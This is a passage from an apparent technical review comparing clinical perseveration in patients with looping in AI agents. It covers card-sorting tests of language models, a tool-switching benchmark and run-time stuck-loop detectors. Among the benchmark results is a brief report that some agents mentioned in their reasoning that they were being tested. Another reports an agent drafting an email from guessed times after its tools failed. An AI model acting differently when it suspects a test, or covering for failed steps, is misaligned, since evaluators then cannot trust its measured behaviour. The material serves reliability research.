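The clinical account fits repeated actions less well. In that account, a response is most likely to recur right after it occurs, but Qwen3-8B almost never repeated a call right after running it and repeated calls more often later. Chen and colleagues chose the later decisions because the agent had looped there, which exaggerates the rise. Even so, the low initial rate is hard to explain with a trace that is strongest at the start.

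Text in a model's context also doesn't fade by itself, and self-reinforcement can strengthen its influence, whereas a patient's earlier word usually loses strength once other words intervene. An engineer can test whether the first call's influence fades by putting neutral steps between that call and the decision while keeping the total context length the same.

### A habit against a rule held in mind

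A three-year-old who has been sorting cards by colour often keeps doing so after an adult says to sort by shape. If the adult asks where the trucks go in the shape game, the child can point to the right pile, but then puts the next card, a red truck, with the red cards.

Bruce Morton and Yuko Munakata modelled this in 2002 using a neural network with two kinds of memory. Latent memory is the changes in the network's connections that build up as the child practises the first rule. Active memory is ongoing activity that represents the current rule, and it becomes stronger as children grow up. To change rules, the child needs an active memory strong enough to overcome the latent one.

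The model explains the correct answer without assuming that the child stores knowledge separately from action. A question about trucks mentions only shape, so a weak memory of the new rule is enough to answer it. A red truck also has a colour, so the two memories conflict. This matters when testing an agent. An agent that correctly answers "Has this search already returned 3,0?" has shown that it can read its record. Using that record to choose the next call is harder, because the task, the tool's name and the earlier calls also influence the choice.

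An agent's habits must work differently from a patient's, because its weights normally stay fixed during a run. A habit that forms over 20 steps has to come from the text in the context. To distinguish it from a preference learned in training, an engineer can present the same situation in a fresh context that states the current facts once and omits the earlier calls. The agent should still favor the action only if the preference came from training.

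*Multi-plasticities*, a chapter on habits and perseveration, distinguishes two principles of learning. Under Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an action becomes more likely when it has a satisfying result. Under the law of exercise, repeating an action makes it more likely whatever the result. The chapter links the law of effect with habits and the law of exercise with perseveration. The frequency bias that Schmied and colleagues studied in models resembles the law of exercise because it also does not depend on reward.

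Such a bias need not come from a fault. *Multi-plasticities* describes experiments in which healthy young adults made a series of unrelated choices involving uncertainty, and earlier trials still influenced their later decisions. The chapter suggests that people save effort by reusing recent mental calculations. A language model may benefit similarly from copying the format of its last successful tool call, but copying the arguments as well becomes a problem.

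Evidence from agents moderately supports this explanation. In MIRAGE-Bench, models often continued a loop that another model had begun, which is expected if the history itself encourages repetition. The evidence lacks a comparison between histories that give the model the same information but contain one, three or six copies of the call. If repetition rises with the number of copies, habit is a good name for the effect. If it depends only on whether the last observation was informative, the weak-signal explanation is better.

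### Failure to monitor one's own output

A person could also perseverate because they don't notice what they are doing. Luria and colleagues investigated this by telling their patient to raise a fist whenever the examiner raised a finger, or the reverse. She usually copied the examiner's movement and then said that her response was correct. She seemed to check her response against the examiner's hand instead of the instruction.

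They then had another person make the same mistakes in front of her. She judged that person's performance somewhat more accurately than her own, but the result was inconclusive because her condition worsened before they could repeat the test. Another patient with frontal damage provided clearer support, as he judged his own errors much less accurately than other people's.

Some agents also appear to check their results against the wrong standard. The Funnel agent's query succeeded every time, so checking for success would never have revealed a problem. It needed to check whether the result contained any rows it didn't already have. The agent in MIRAGE-Bench that kept clicking on a missing element seems not to have noticed the failure at all, which is a more basic problem.

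Poor monitoring can't account for all loops, because agents often notice that they are repeating themselves and still continue. The model that kept naming Repotoire wrote "stop looping" and then named it again. Buckingham and Christman describe something similar in patients, who are often startled by their own repeated words. They recognise the error afterwards but have trouble preventing the next one. Monitoring therefore needs separate tests of whether the agent detects the repetition and whether its next action changes.

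We also don't know whether an agent has special trouble recognizing its own errors. An engineer could give a model the same log twice, once as its own history and once as another agent's, and ask it each time to judge the last action. If the model found more errors in the second version, that would match the pattern in Luria and colleagues' second patient. The engineer would have to keep the log's wording and position the same, because a model's own history differs from another agent's mainly in how the harness labels the text.

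### Trouble attending to what used to be irrelevant

Someone who can give up an old strategy may still fail to adopt a new one because they have learned to ignore the information it requires. *The rat's not for turning* calls this learned irrelevance. Suppose a person sorts patterned shapes by colour for a long time, and the correct rule then changes to pattern. The person has to stop attending to colour and start attending to pattern, and could fail at either step.

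Researchers can separate the steps by replacing one of the features. To test whether a person can leave the old rule, they keep colour, replace pattern with a new feature such as size, and make the new feature correct. The person has never learned to ignore size, so continued sorting by colour suggests perseveration. To test for learned irrelevance, they remove colour, add size as a distraction, and make pattern correct. The person can no longer follow the old rule, so if they still have trouble, they are probably ignoring pattern.

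Adrian Owen and colleagues used this approach in 1993 and found that patients with frontal damage had trouble shifting attention away from the old feature, while people taking medication for Parkinson's disease had trouble shifting it to the feature they had learned to ignore. Both groups could get the same poor score on an ordinary card sorting test. Animal studies of a simpler task, in which the rewarded option becomes the unrewarded one and vice versa, also suggest that both processes matter. *The rat's not for turning* reports that the balance between them varies with the species, the stimuli and the amount of training.

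Agents might learn to ignore things too. If a status field reads "ok" for 30 steps, an agent may ignore a change to "partial". It may also overlook a tool that was useless early in the task. The agent studies described so far don't distinguish this from difficulty abandoning the old approach, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

The clinical method transfers easily to tools. Suppose an agent keeps using a search that no longer works and never goes back to a directory listing that didn't help earlier. An engineer can make two copies of the run. The harness removes the search in the first copy and replaces the directory listing with an equivalent tool under another name in the second. An agent that has trouble leaving the search should recover in the first copy, and an agent that is ignoring the listing should recover in the second. If it recovers in both, either problem could have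 been enough to keep it stuck.

### Damage, brain chemistry and the limits of the comparison

The clinical explanations come partly from knowing where a patient's brain is damaged, but the map is untidy. Ray and Chengappa summarise Sandson and Albert's original scheme as follows:

| Type of perseveration | Area of damage |
|---|---|
| Recurrent | back of the left hemisphere |
| Continuous | frontal lobe and basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain |
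| Stuck-in-set | frontal lobe |

Niki and colleagues instead associate the continuous type with damage to the right hemisphere, and note that the stuck-in-set type is common in Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia. Brenda Milner's 1963 card sorting study pointed to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes. These findings can all be correct if changing a response depends on circuits that connect several areas.

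Damage makes patients perseverate, but Doan and colleagues reduced repetition in a language model by switching off attention heads and neurons that help it copy. A loop can therefore result from a copying mechanism that works as it should. This is still compatible with a clinical theory in which damage removes the inhibition of a normal tendency to repeat. Mahaut and Franzon found some heads that lowered the probability of a loop. Switching those off would imitate a frontal injury more closely and show whether the model also has a similar form of inhibition.

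The weak-signal explanation may have a chemical basis. Stephen Gotts and colleagues proposed in 2002 that a shortage of acetylcholine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, makes cells less sensitive to new input and so more likely to continue processing the old. Buckingham and Christman connect this with Alzheimer's disease, in which acetylcholine is low and perseveration is common. They also report that drugs acting on the dopamine system can improve the ability to suppress responses. However, *Multi-plasticities* describes an experiment in which drugs that imitate dopamine made rats repeat unrewarded responses more often.

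Temperature resembles a brain chemical more than any other agent setting does, but only superficially, in that it affects every choice at once. Gotts and colleagues propose that acetylcholine changes how much new input counts compared with old activity. Changing the temperature can break a loop without making the new observation any more influential.

Language models also differ from patients in how they learned. When a model extends a repeated pattern, it is doing what its training on text rewarded, even if the agent's task requires it to stop. People also benefit from repeating themselves, but they learn from the consequences of their actions from birth. Many agents now receive some training of that kind, but only after the model has learned to continue text.

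The most useful difference is that engineers can read an agent's record. They can also reset a saved context to the moment before an error and remove one memory, which a clinician can't do with a patient. Theories that researchers have debated for decades using a few unusual patients therefore become fairly easy to test in an agent, although the results will apply only to the agent.

### Which explanations fit agents best

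The ratings below refer to how well the existing evidence matches each explanation.

| Clinical explanation | Counterpart in an agent | Fit | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia: the person has forgotten the answer | The context no longer contains the call or its result | Strong | Restore the record and count repeats |
| Failure of executive control | The agent states the relevant fact but doesn't act on it | Good for the behaviour, poor for its timing | Add unrelated requirements while keeping the main task the same |
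| Weak new signal, normal old trace | The next step is poorly learned, or the observation is uninformative | Good for text, mixed for actions | Make the observation clearer, and separately vary the distance from the old call |
| Habit stronger than the current rule | Many copies of a call outweigh an instruction or result | Moderate | Give the same information with one, three or six copies of the call |
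| Failure to monitor one's own output | The agent doesn't notice the repeat, or checks the wrong thing | Good for some loops, ruled out for others | Present the same log as the agent's own and as another agent's |
| Learned irrelevance | The agent ignores a tool or field that was useless earlier | Untested | Remove the failing tool in one copy of the run and rename the ignored one in another |

Executive failure, the weak signal and habit are harder to separate than the table suggests. In all three, the old response prevails over the right one, so strengthening the right action will help whichever is the cause. A clearer tool message, for instance, gives the agent a stronger new signal and also makes its error easier to see. It is better to vary the number of copies first, because an engineer can do that without changing what the agent knows.

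## Testing whether an agent can change strategy

The usual clinical test for stuck-in-set perseveration is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg devised in 1948. Researchers have given the test to language models, and a 2026 study adapted it for agents by replacing the cards with tools.

### How the card sorting test works

The examiner lays out four key cards, which show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The person then places up to 128 other cards, one at a time, under whichever key card seems to match. A card with two red crosses goes under the red triangle if the rule is colour, under the green stars if it is number, and under the yellow crosses if it is shape.

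The examiner never states the rule and says only whether each placement is correct. Ten correct placements in a row complete a category, and the rule then changes without warning. The test has no time limit, as Nyhus and Barceló (2009) explain in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment*. It ends when the person has completed six categories or used all the cards.

Suppose a person has just completed the colour category and the rule is now shape.

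| Card | Rule the person follows | Feedback | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | colour | incorrect | unavoidable |
| 2 | colour | incorrect | perseverative |
| 3 | number | incorrect | efficient |
| 4 to 6 | shape | correct | none |
| 7 | number | incorrect | set loss |
| 8 | shape | correct | none |

The error on card 3 is called efficient because the person has dropped colour and is trying one of the two remaining rules. On card 7 the person abandons a rule that was working, which clinicians call a failure to maintain set.

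Scoring systems disagree about some of these cards. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, count perseverative errors as

$$PE = \sum_{i} I(r_i = r_{\text{prev}} \text{ and } r_i \neq r_{\text{current}})$$

where $r_i$ is the rule behind response $i$, and $I$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This formula counts card 1 as well as card 2, although nobody could have known at card 1 that the rule had changed.

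In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) count a response as perseverative only if feedback has already ruled out the rule it follows. They divide the number of these responses by the number of turns on which at least one rule has been ruled out. In the example, two of the seven cards from 2 to 8 count (cards 2 and 7), so the rate is 29%.

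The usual score for failure to maintain set would miss card 7, because it counts an error only after at least five correct placements in a row. Nyhus and Barceló point out that even young, healthy people often lose a rule sooner than that after a change. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore lower the requirement to three.

The cards can also be ambiguous. A card with one red circle matches the card with one red triangle in both colour and number, so a correct match doesn't show which rule the person used. Nelson introduced a simpler, less ambiguous version in *A Modified Card Sorting Test Sensitive to Frontal Lobe Defects*, partly because this problem limited the test's value for research.

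### What the test shows in patients

Brenda Milner made the test famous by giving it to epilepsy patients before and after surgeons removed part of their brains. In *Brenda Milner*, Kolb (2022) gives the average number of categories the patients completed.

| Area removed | Before surgery | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Upper outer (dorsolateral) frontal lobe | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Lower frontal (orbitofrontal) and temporal lobe | 5.3 | 4.9 |
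| Back of the brain | 4.5 | 4.6 |

In Milner's 1963 report, the dorsolateral patients made more perseverative errors than the other patients, but about as many non-perseverative ones. Milner concluded that they completed few categories because they perseverated. For decades, many clinicians treated a poor score as a sign of frontal damage.

Later studies support the average difference but not the use of scores to diagnose individuals. A 2003 analysis that combined 42 studies found more perseverative errors after frontal damage than after damage elsewhere. But in 1991, Anderson and colleagues correctly classified only 62% of patients as frontal or non-frontal from their scores. In a 1993 study of epilepsy, patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, made more perseverative errors than frontal patients did. Nyhus and Barceló conclude that the traditional scores are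 neither valid nor specific markers of frontal function.

Damage to the front of the frontal lobes can cause set losses as well as perseverative errors. Barceló and Knight showed in 2002 that the non-perseverative score combines efficient errors with set losses, and that frontal patients and healthy people make the two at different rates.

A poor score doesn't by itself show which ability failed, because the task requires several, including attention, memory and learning from feedback. This is also true when a language model takes the test.

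### Why studies of language models disagree

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave a text version of the card-sorting test to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It used 102 cards and 30 wordings of the prompt, and told the models that the rule would change. The models placed 27% to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for typical adults and about 25% for random placement. They followed the previous rule on 31% to 50% of cards. They did not improve as they spent longer on a rule, and their accuracy declined over the conversation.

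Hao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 64 cards, shown as images or described in text, and had the models either answer directly or reason step by step first. The table gives the average number of categories completed over ten runs.

| Model | Direct, images | Direct, text | Reasoning, images | Reasoning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
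| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Thirty healthy adults averaged 4.73. When Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a task about classifying alien planetary systems, the models did about as well as on the original version, so the models had probably not just memorised a well-known test.

Differences in prompting explain most of the disagreement. De Langis and colleagues did not let their models reason before answering. The models in the other study were among the strongest of their time, and they also failed when they could not reason first. De Langis and colleagues justified the restriction by saying that people have to respond quickly in such experiments, but the standard card sorting test is untimed, so the models faced a harder condition than patients do.

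The direct-answer results also show why the number of perseverative errors can mislead. Gemini 1.5 Pro made only 1.7 of them per run when it answered directly from images, fewer than the human average of 6.9. But it also made 40 other errors, and it had almost never learned a rule that it could then persist with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 6.3 perseverative errors in its best condition, but up to five of those were the unavoidable error on the first card after a rule change.

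Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly with reasoning switched on. The best models matched or exceeded the human range on text. Models generally did worse on images, where the weaker ones made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to a rule that feedback had shown to be wrong. Adding background colour as a fourth possible rule made both problems worse.

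Perception may cause part of the difficulty with images. A model that mistakes a green card for a blue one can apply the right rule, be told its answer is wrong, and reasonably abandon the rule. A text description removes this risk, so text is the better format for testing set-shifting alone.

The models also had help that patients don't get, because their context contained every earlier card and its feedback. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave 11 people the same record, their average score rose from 0.78 to 0.84 out of 1. The record alone is evidently not enough, since the models studied by de Langis and colleagues could also read the earlier feedback. Automatic notes restating the model's current guess and the feedback seemed to help on the hard image version, but the effect was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

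So the text version is probably too easy to reveal much about current models that can reason. It also gives the model one small decision at a time, with clear feedback on each, whereas an agent has to choose among many tools in the middle of a larger job without being told whether each choice was right.

### A set-shifting test for agents

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaces the sorting rules with groups of interchangeable tools. In the main experiment, a user repeatedly asks the agent to arrange a meeting. The agent has to check the participants' preferences, time zones and rooms, find a free slot, and draft an email without sending it. It has three groups of five tools for finding a slot. All 15 tools accept the same arguments and have neutral names, but only one group works at any time. Tools in the other two groups return only a failure message.

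Each run starts with group A working, and group B replaces it after turn 15. After turn 40, the software saves the session and continues it in three branches, where group A works again, group B keeps working as a control, or group C works for the first time. The two changed branches split again after turn 65 and continue to turn 90. Because the branches share the same history, a difference between a changed branch and its control comes from either the change or random variation.

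Ye tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and MiMo-V2.5 in 16 of these branching runs each. The harness never compressed the history, so the agents could always read which calls had failed. An agent that didn't switch was therefore failing to use information it still had.

Set-shifting accuracy is calculated from the share of slot-finding calls that go to the working group after each change. If $s_k$ is the share after change $k$, then

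$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Suppose an agent sends 80% of these calls to the working group after the first change and 50% after the second. Its accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, the chance that two calls, one picked at random from each period, both went to the working group. Because the shares are multiplied, accuracy falls with more changes even if the agent performs equally well after each one. An agent that sends 80% of these calls to the working group after each of three changes scores 0.51, so comparisons are fair only between runs with the same number of changes.

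Ye also measured completion. A turn is complete if the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, uses the necessary supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the email. Extra calls to the failing groups don't affect completion.

The results below cover turns 41 to 65, after group C first started working. The accuracy column also includes the earlier change from A to B.

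| Model | Accuracy | Calls that went to C | Turns with no call to C | Turns that used all three groups | Turns completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 25% | 13% | 51% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 40% | 34% | 20% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 23% | 57% | 15% | 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.06 | 17% | 39% | 46% | 60% |

### Why GPT-5.5 scored low but finished the work

GPT-5.5 usually found the working group but kept calling the others too. An agent that calls each of the three groups once per turn can complete every turn, but only a third of its calls go to the working group. If that agent had also split its calls evenly between two groups after the previous change, its accuracy would be $0.5 \times 0.33 = 0.17$, close to GPT-5.5's 0.14.

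In the control branch, group B kept working, but GPT-5.5 sent it only 52% of its slot-finding calls. Spreading calls out was therefore partly a general habit, and the change to group C made it worse.

Extra calls protect an agent against a tool that might fail, but they take time and money. Here they were mostly wasted, because GPT-5.5 had 25 turns to learn that groups A and B no longer worked. The user still got the draft email, though, which matters more in most jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had almost the same accuracy but completed fewer than half as many turns, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy could not tell an inefficient agent from a stuck one.

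Ye tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a smaller experiment with six runs. After the change to group C, it behaved much like GPT-5.5, sending 34% of its calls to the working group and completing 99% of turns.

### Which failures were perseveration

An agent can perseverate on a tool group only if it had settled on that group before the change. Ye therefore checked whether at least 80% of an agent's slot-finding calls went to group B during turns 36 to 40. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10. When these agents later missed group C, they went back to B on 100% of those turns for DeepSeek and 93% for Gemini. Returning to B closely matches the perseverative error in card sorting.

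MiMo-V2.5 met the standard in only two runs, mostly because it never settled on the working group, much like Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered the card test directly. When group A started working again after turn 40, 82% of MiMo's calls went to it, but in the control branch, where B kept working, only 40% went to B. The 82% therefore probably reflects a bias toward group A that MiMo had all along, rather than a successful switch.

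DeepSeek's runs differed greatly because the model tended to choose a group early and keep it. In one run it was still using group A at turn 41, although A had not worked since turn 15. After two failed calls it wrote "All failed", took some possible times from the time zone tool, and drafted the email anyway. It did much the same for the next 24 turns. A check for identical calls could miss this because the names and dates changed with each request.

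A clearer failure message made little difference to accuracy. Ye reran one sequence of changes with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 used all three groups less often, but its accuracy stayed about the same (0.06 before and 0.05 after). DeepSeek's accuracy also stayed about the same. The tests were small, with five and four runs. The message also left out what would work instead, so a more helpful one might still improve accuracy.

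The descriptions of the tools had a larger effect. In two other sets of tasks, Ye described the same groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. In 53 of 64 matched pairs, agents used fewer groups per turn when the groups were described as rivals. With five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five on each turn to calling about one. Using fewer groups helps only if the agent settles on the right one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also narrowed its choice on the storage tasks, but usually to a group that didn't work.

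These patterns don't seem to depend on the agent software. Ye repeated a shorter version of the test with different software, running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and MiMo four times each, and each model behaved much as it had before.

### What an instruction to switch can do

Ye also added a short policy to the agent's standing instructions. Under this policy, the agent was to keep using whichever tool had succeeded most recently, switch to a different group as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. Each model did eight runs with the policy.

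| Model | Accuracy without the policy | Accuracy with the policy | Turns that missed a newly working group, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61%, 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34%, 44% |

These figures average over several sequences of changes, so some differ from those for the single change to group C.

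The policy worked very well for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, which shows that both could switch but often didn't by default. In one DeepSeek run with the policy, the agent tried a tool from group B, then one from A, then one from C within the first turn after the change. It then used only C. For MiMo, the policy barely changed accuracy, and the agent missed the newly working group more often.

GPT-5.5 improved partly because the policy told it not to mix groups, which had caused its low accuracy. The fall in missed groups from 18% to 0% is better evidence that it also adapted more reliably.

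The policy of always switching after a failure also suits this test unusually well, because a tool that fails once here will keep failing until the next change. Real tools sometimes fail at random. If a good tool fails on one call in ten, an agent following this policy will abandon it about every tenth call. Before adopting such a policy, an engineer should check how the agent behaves when the right response to an error is to try again.

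### Building a test for one's own agent

An engineer can build a similar test from jobs the agent already does. Suppose an agent answers questions about customers' orders and can look them up through a database, a search service or a daily export. The engineer makes simulated versions of these tools that return the same information in the same format, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Give the tools neutral descriptions and change their order between runs, so that a preference for one name or position doesn't look like a habit.
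2. Let only one tool work, and continue until the agent clearly relies on it. Record the runs in which it never does, because they reveal a different problem.
3. Save the session and continue it from the same point with and without a silent change of the working tool.
4. Count the calls to the old tool after its first failure, the calls until the agent finds the new one, any later returns to a failed tool, and the tasks completed.
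5. Add a branch in which the working tool fails once and then recovers, so that an agent which switches too readily also loses points.

The change should come at an unpredictable time. Haznitrama and colleagues changed the card rule after every five correct answers and scored each completed rule as five divided by the number of cards it took. On the easy version, which has three possible rules, a perfect reasoner who never expected a change would average about 0.79 if all the cards were unambiguous. People who could see the history averaged about 0.86. Ambiguous cards may have raised their scores, but these people may also have learned when to expect a change.

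The agent should run in its usual harness. Ye's agents kept their full history, so the results don't cover cases where a summary omits a tool's failure. Running the test with context compression on and off would separate the effect of such omissions from difficulty in switching. The engineer should also search the agent's reasoning for signs that it recognises it is being tested. Ye found explicit mentions of a test, benchmark or experiment in 37 of MiMo's 44,240 reasoning passages and in none of DeepSeek's 35,095.

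A few runs are not enough to test an agent that either switches fully or not at all. Even with 16 runs, DeepSeek's average accuracy after the change to group C was uncertain by about 0.18 in either direction. The number of runs that ended with the agent stuck is a better measure to report than the average, because an average of 0.4 could come from an agent that always splits its calls or from one that fails completely in more than half its runs.

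### Whether the score predicts loops in real work

Nobody has yet shown that agents with poor set-shifting scores loop more often in ordinary tasks. The closest evidence comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who compared ten models' scores on the hard text version of card sorting with their scores on a benchmark of how well models handle task changes during a conversation. The correlation was weak (r = 0.24) and not significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to meet the usual standard of significance, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate link.

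The link is probably incomplete, because a set-shifting test covers only agents that keep to a method after it stops working. In the server-counting run, the search tool worked the same way throughout, and the agent failed to take the next step. An agent that repeats a call because a summary removed the record of it could also do well on a test that leaves its history intact.

General ability could make set-shifting scores appear to predict loops even if the ability to switch strategies doesn't affect looping, because stronger models may do better on every test and also loop less. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, the combined score on card sorting and two other psychological tests correlated strongly with scores on ordinary benchmarks (r = 0.86).

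An engineer can check whether the set-shifting score is useful by measuring the loop rate on a fixed set of ordinary tasks for many combinations of model, prompt and compression setting. The score is useful if it predicts the loop rate among combinations that solve about the same number of tasks. A stronger check is to add an instruction like Ye's policy to one agent and measure the score and the loop rate again. If the score rises and the loop rate stays the same, the instruction has improved the agent's test performance without fixing its loops.

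## Detecting a stuck agent during a run

A run-time detector is a program that monitors an agent's run and raises an alarm if the agent seems stuck. Tests before release can show which agents tend to get stuck, and Hou and colleagues' scanner can find missing limits in the code, but neither detects when a live run goes wrong. The detector has to decide before the run ends, and because it decides again at every step, even rare mistakes add up.

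Detectors differ in the access they need. Any harness can compare tool calls, but it can compare states only if it can observe the environment. Some detectors use the model's token probabilities or internal activity, which engineers often can't see when they use another company's model through an API.

### Matching calls exactly

The open-source coding agent OpenHands has a detector that is on by default. Its guide, OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, lists five patterns that raise an alarm:

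- the same action with the same observation, four times
- the same action with an error, three times
- three messages in a row from the agent, with no user input or progress
- two action-observation pairs that alternate for six cycles
- repeated errors about the size of the context

The comparison ignores timestamps and ID numbers but includes the agent's stated thought. An agent that gives a new reason for each identical call could therefore go undetected by the first rule.

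*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose detector acts sooner. The harness turns each call's tool name and arguments into a fingerprint, a short code that is identical for identical calls. It keeps the last 20 fingerprints and steps in when one appears three times, even if other calls came in between. Bui added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read the same non-existent file. The fingerprint leaves out the observation, so an agent that reruns its tests after each of three edits can also trigger the detector.

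OpenDev's published pseudocode checks the whole window on every turn, so after a third repeat it would also block the next call, even if the agent had moved on to something new. The check should apply only to the current call's fingerprint.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that allows more repeats and counts only consecutive calls. Its harness reminds the agent to change approach after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failing calls. A call with different arguments resets the count. Successful calls never end the run, so this harness would not have stopped the Funnel agent that ran the same successful query 254 times.

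According to *Loop detection*, the agent software OpenClaw waits even longer, warning at 10 repeats and blocking at 20 if the results are also identical. This detector is off by default because the strongest models rarely need it. When the context is compressed after an overflow, a separate guard, on by default, checks the next three calls and ends the run if all three are identical and return the same result. This guard would miss an agent that repeats a summarised call once and then moves on.

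In the server-counting run, Chen and colleagues' rule flags the second of the three searches. OpenDev would act on the third if all three fell within 20 calls, and the other detectors would do nothing. A researcher measuring loops can use a low threshold, but a false alarm in a product interrupts someone's work.

The detector also needs a rule for calls made in the same response. If a model requests the same file five times in one response, it hasn't yet seen a result that could change what it does next. OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection*, a guide from a service that provides access to many models, therefore counts the five calls as one. OpenDev's pseudocode counts each call separately. CLFutureX, a contributor to OpenHands, reported that the project's detector missed loops in which each response made several calls, because it was designed to handle one action and one observation at a time.

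### Comparing wording and meaning

Exact matching misses the agent that kept rewording its search for a time zone bug. Word overlap can catch this, as the 75% rule for reasoning in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* did. A more flexible method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector then measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

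$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the texts are very similar.

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,575 runs of an agent that answered questions about the stock market. Of these runs, 57 contained a useless loop. One method looked for sequences of at least three steps that recurred unusually often within a run. Another looked for similar outputs from related steps. The table gives each method's best result, with some counts calculated from the published rates.

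| Method | Looping runs found, of 57 | False alarms, of 1,518 healthy runs | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of steps | 25 | 525 | 5% |
| Repeated sequences | 50 | about 115 | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 | 16% |
| Repeated sequences, confirmed by similar outputs | 49 | about 30 | 62% |

Combining the two better methods removed about three-quarters of the false alarms produced by checking for repeated sequences alone, and lost only one correct detection of a loop. Many of the similarity method's false alarms came from tables of share prices. Tables for two companies have the same layout, so their vectors are close even when the prices differ greatly.

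These figures are probably optimistic for a live detector, because George and colleagues analysed finished runs and chose the thresholds that worked best on those same runs. The combined method's overall accuracy of 98% is also only a small improvement, since a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 96% of the runs.

Embeddings can also miss an important change. *The test passed* and *the test did not pass* share a topic and most of their words, so a similarity check may treat the second as a repeat of the first. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) audited nine such checks in software and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The checks served different purposes, so a threshold borrowed from another program is unlikely to suit a loop detector.

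### Checking whether anything has changed

A detector with access to the environment can identify loops without relying on wording. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state. The state consists of visible facts such as the agent's location, what it is carrying and which actions are available. It excludes the history and the step number, which change even in a loop. The check happens before the action runs, so the harness can intercept a repeat.

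*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes an agent that operates Android phones. Its detector fingerprints the elements on the screen and raises an alarm in any of these cases:

- the agent has taken the same action in the same state three times in the last 12 steps
- three actions in a row have left the screen unchanged
- the last eight steps have shown no more than two different screens

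The last rule catches an agent that moves back and forth, as Gemini 3 did between the pages for Rewari and Bawal in LLM-WikiRace. Gemini 3's occasional visits to other pages would have delayed the alarm. After each alarm, the detector raises no others for three steps, so that one problem doesn't set off several alarms.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. The phone detector, for instance, hides the clock so that a new time doesn't count as one. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a system for agents that use a computer's graphical interface, treats three steps without a visible change as a stall. It doesn't count steps that run shell commands, because a command can do useful work without altering the screen.

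A tool for observing the state can also change it. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent whose screenshot tool closed a drop-down menu before the agent could choose an option, so the agent kept reopening the menu. Comparing successive screenshots would have shown that nothing was changing, even though the tool was at fault.

State checks work badly for research tasks because an agent can learn a lot from reading ten documents without changing the environment. The detector should therefore count new information as a change. State checks can also miss a stuck agent that keeps replacing a line of code with slightly different versions, since each version changes the state even if the program is no closer to working.

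### Using a second model as judge

A second model can read the recent steps and judge whether the agent is making progress. It can recognise that the three time zone searches test the same idea, but each check costs money and the second model makes mistakes too.

*The cognitive companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested a judge that ran after every second step. It read the latest three steps and labelled the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If it detected a problem, it added guidance to the agent's context. The judge increased computation by about 11% and reduced repetition by 52% to 62% on tasks prone to loops, but it made no difference or did harm on more structured tasks. The main experiment had only six tasks, with three runs per condition, and the reduction in repetition doesn't measure how often the judge's labels were correct. A judge that reads only three steps also can't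 recognise a longer cycle.

Calling the judge only when a simple rule flags suspicious behavior takes less compute. *CANDID* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. When a deliberately sensitive rule detects repeated actions, the judge reads the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action. Recovery begins only if the judge confirms a loop or recommends a change of strategy.

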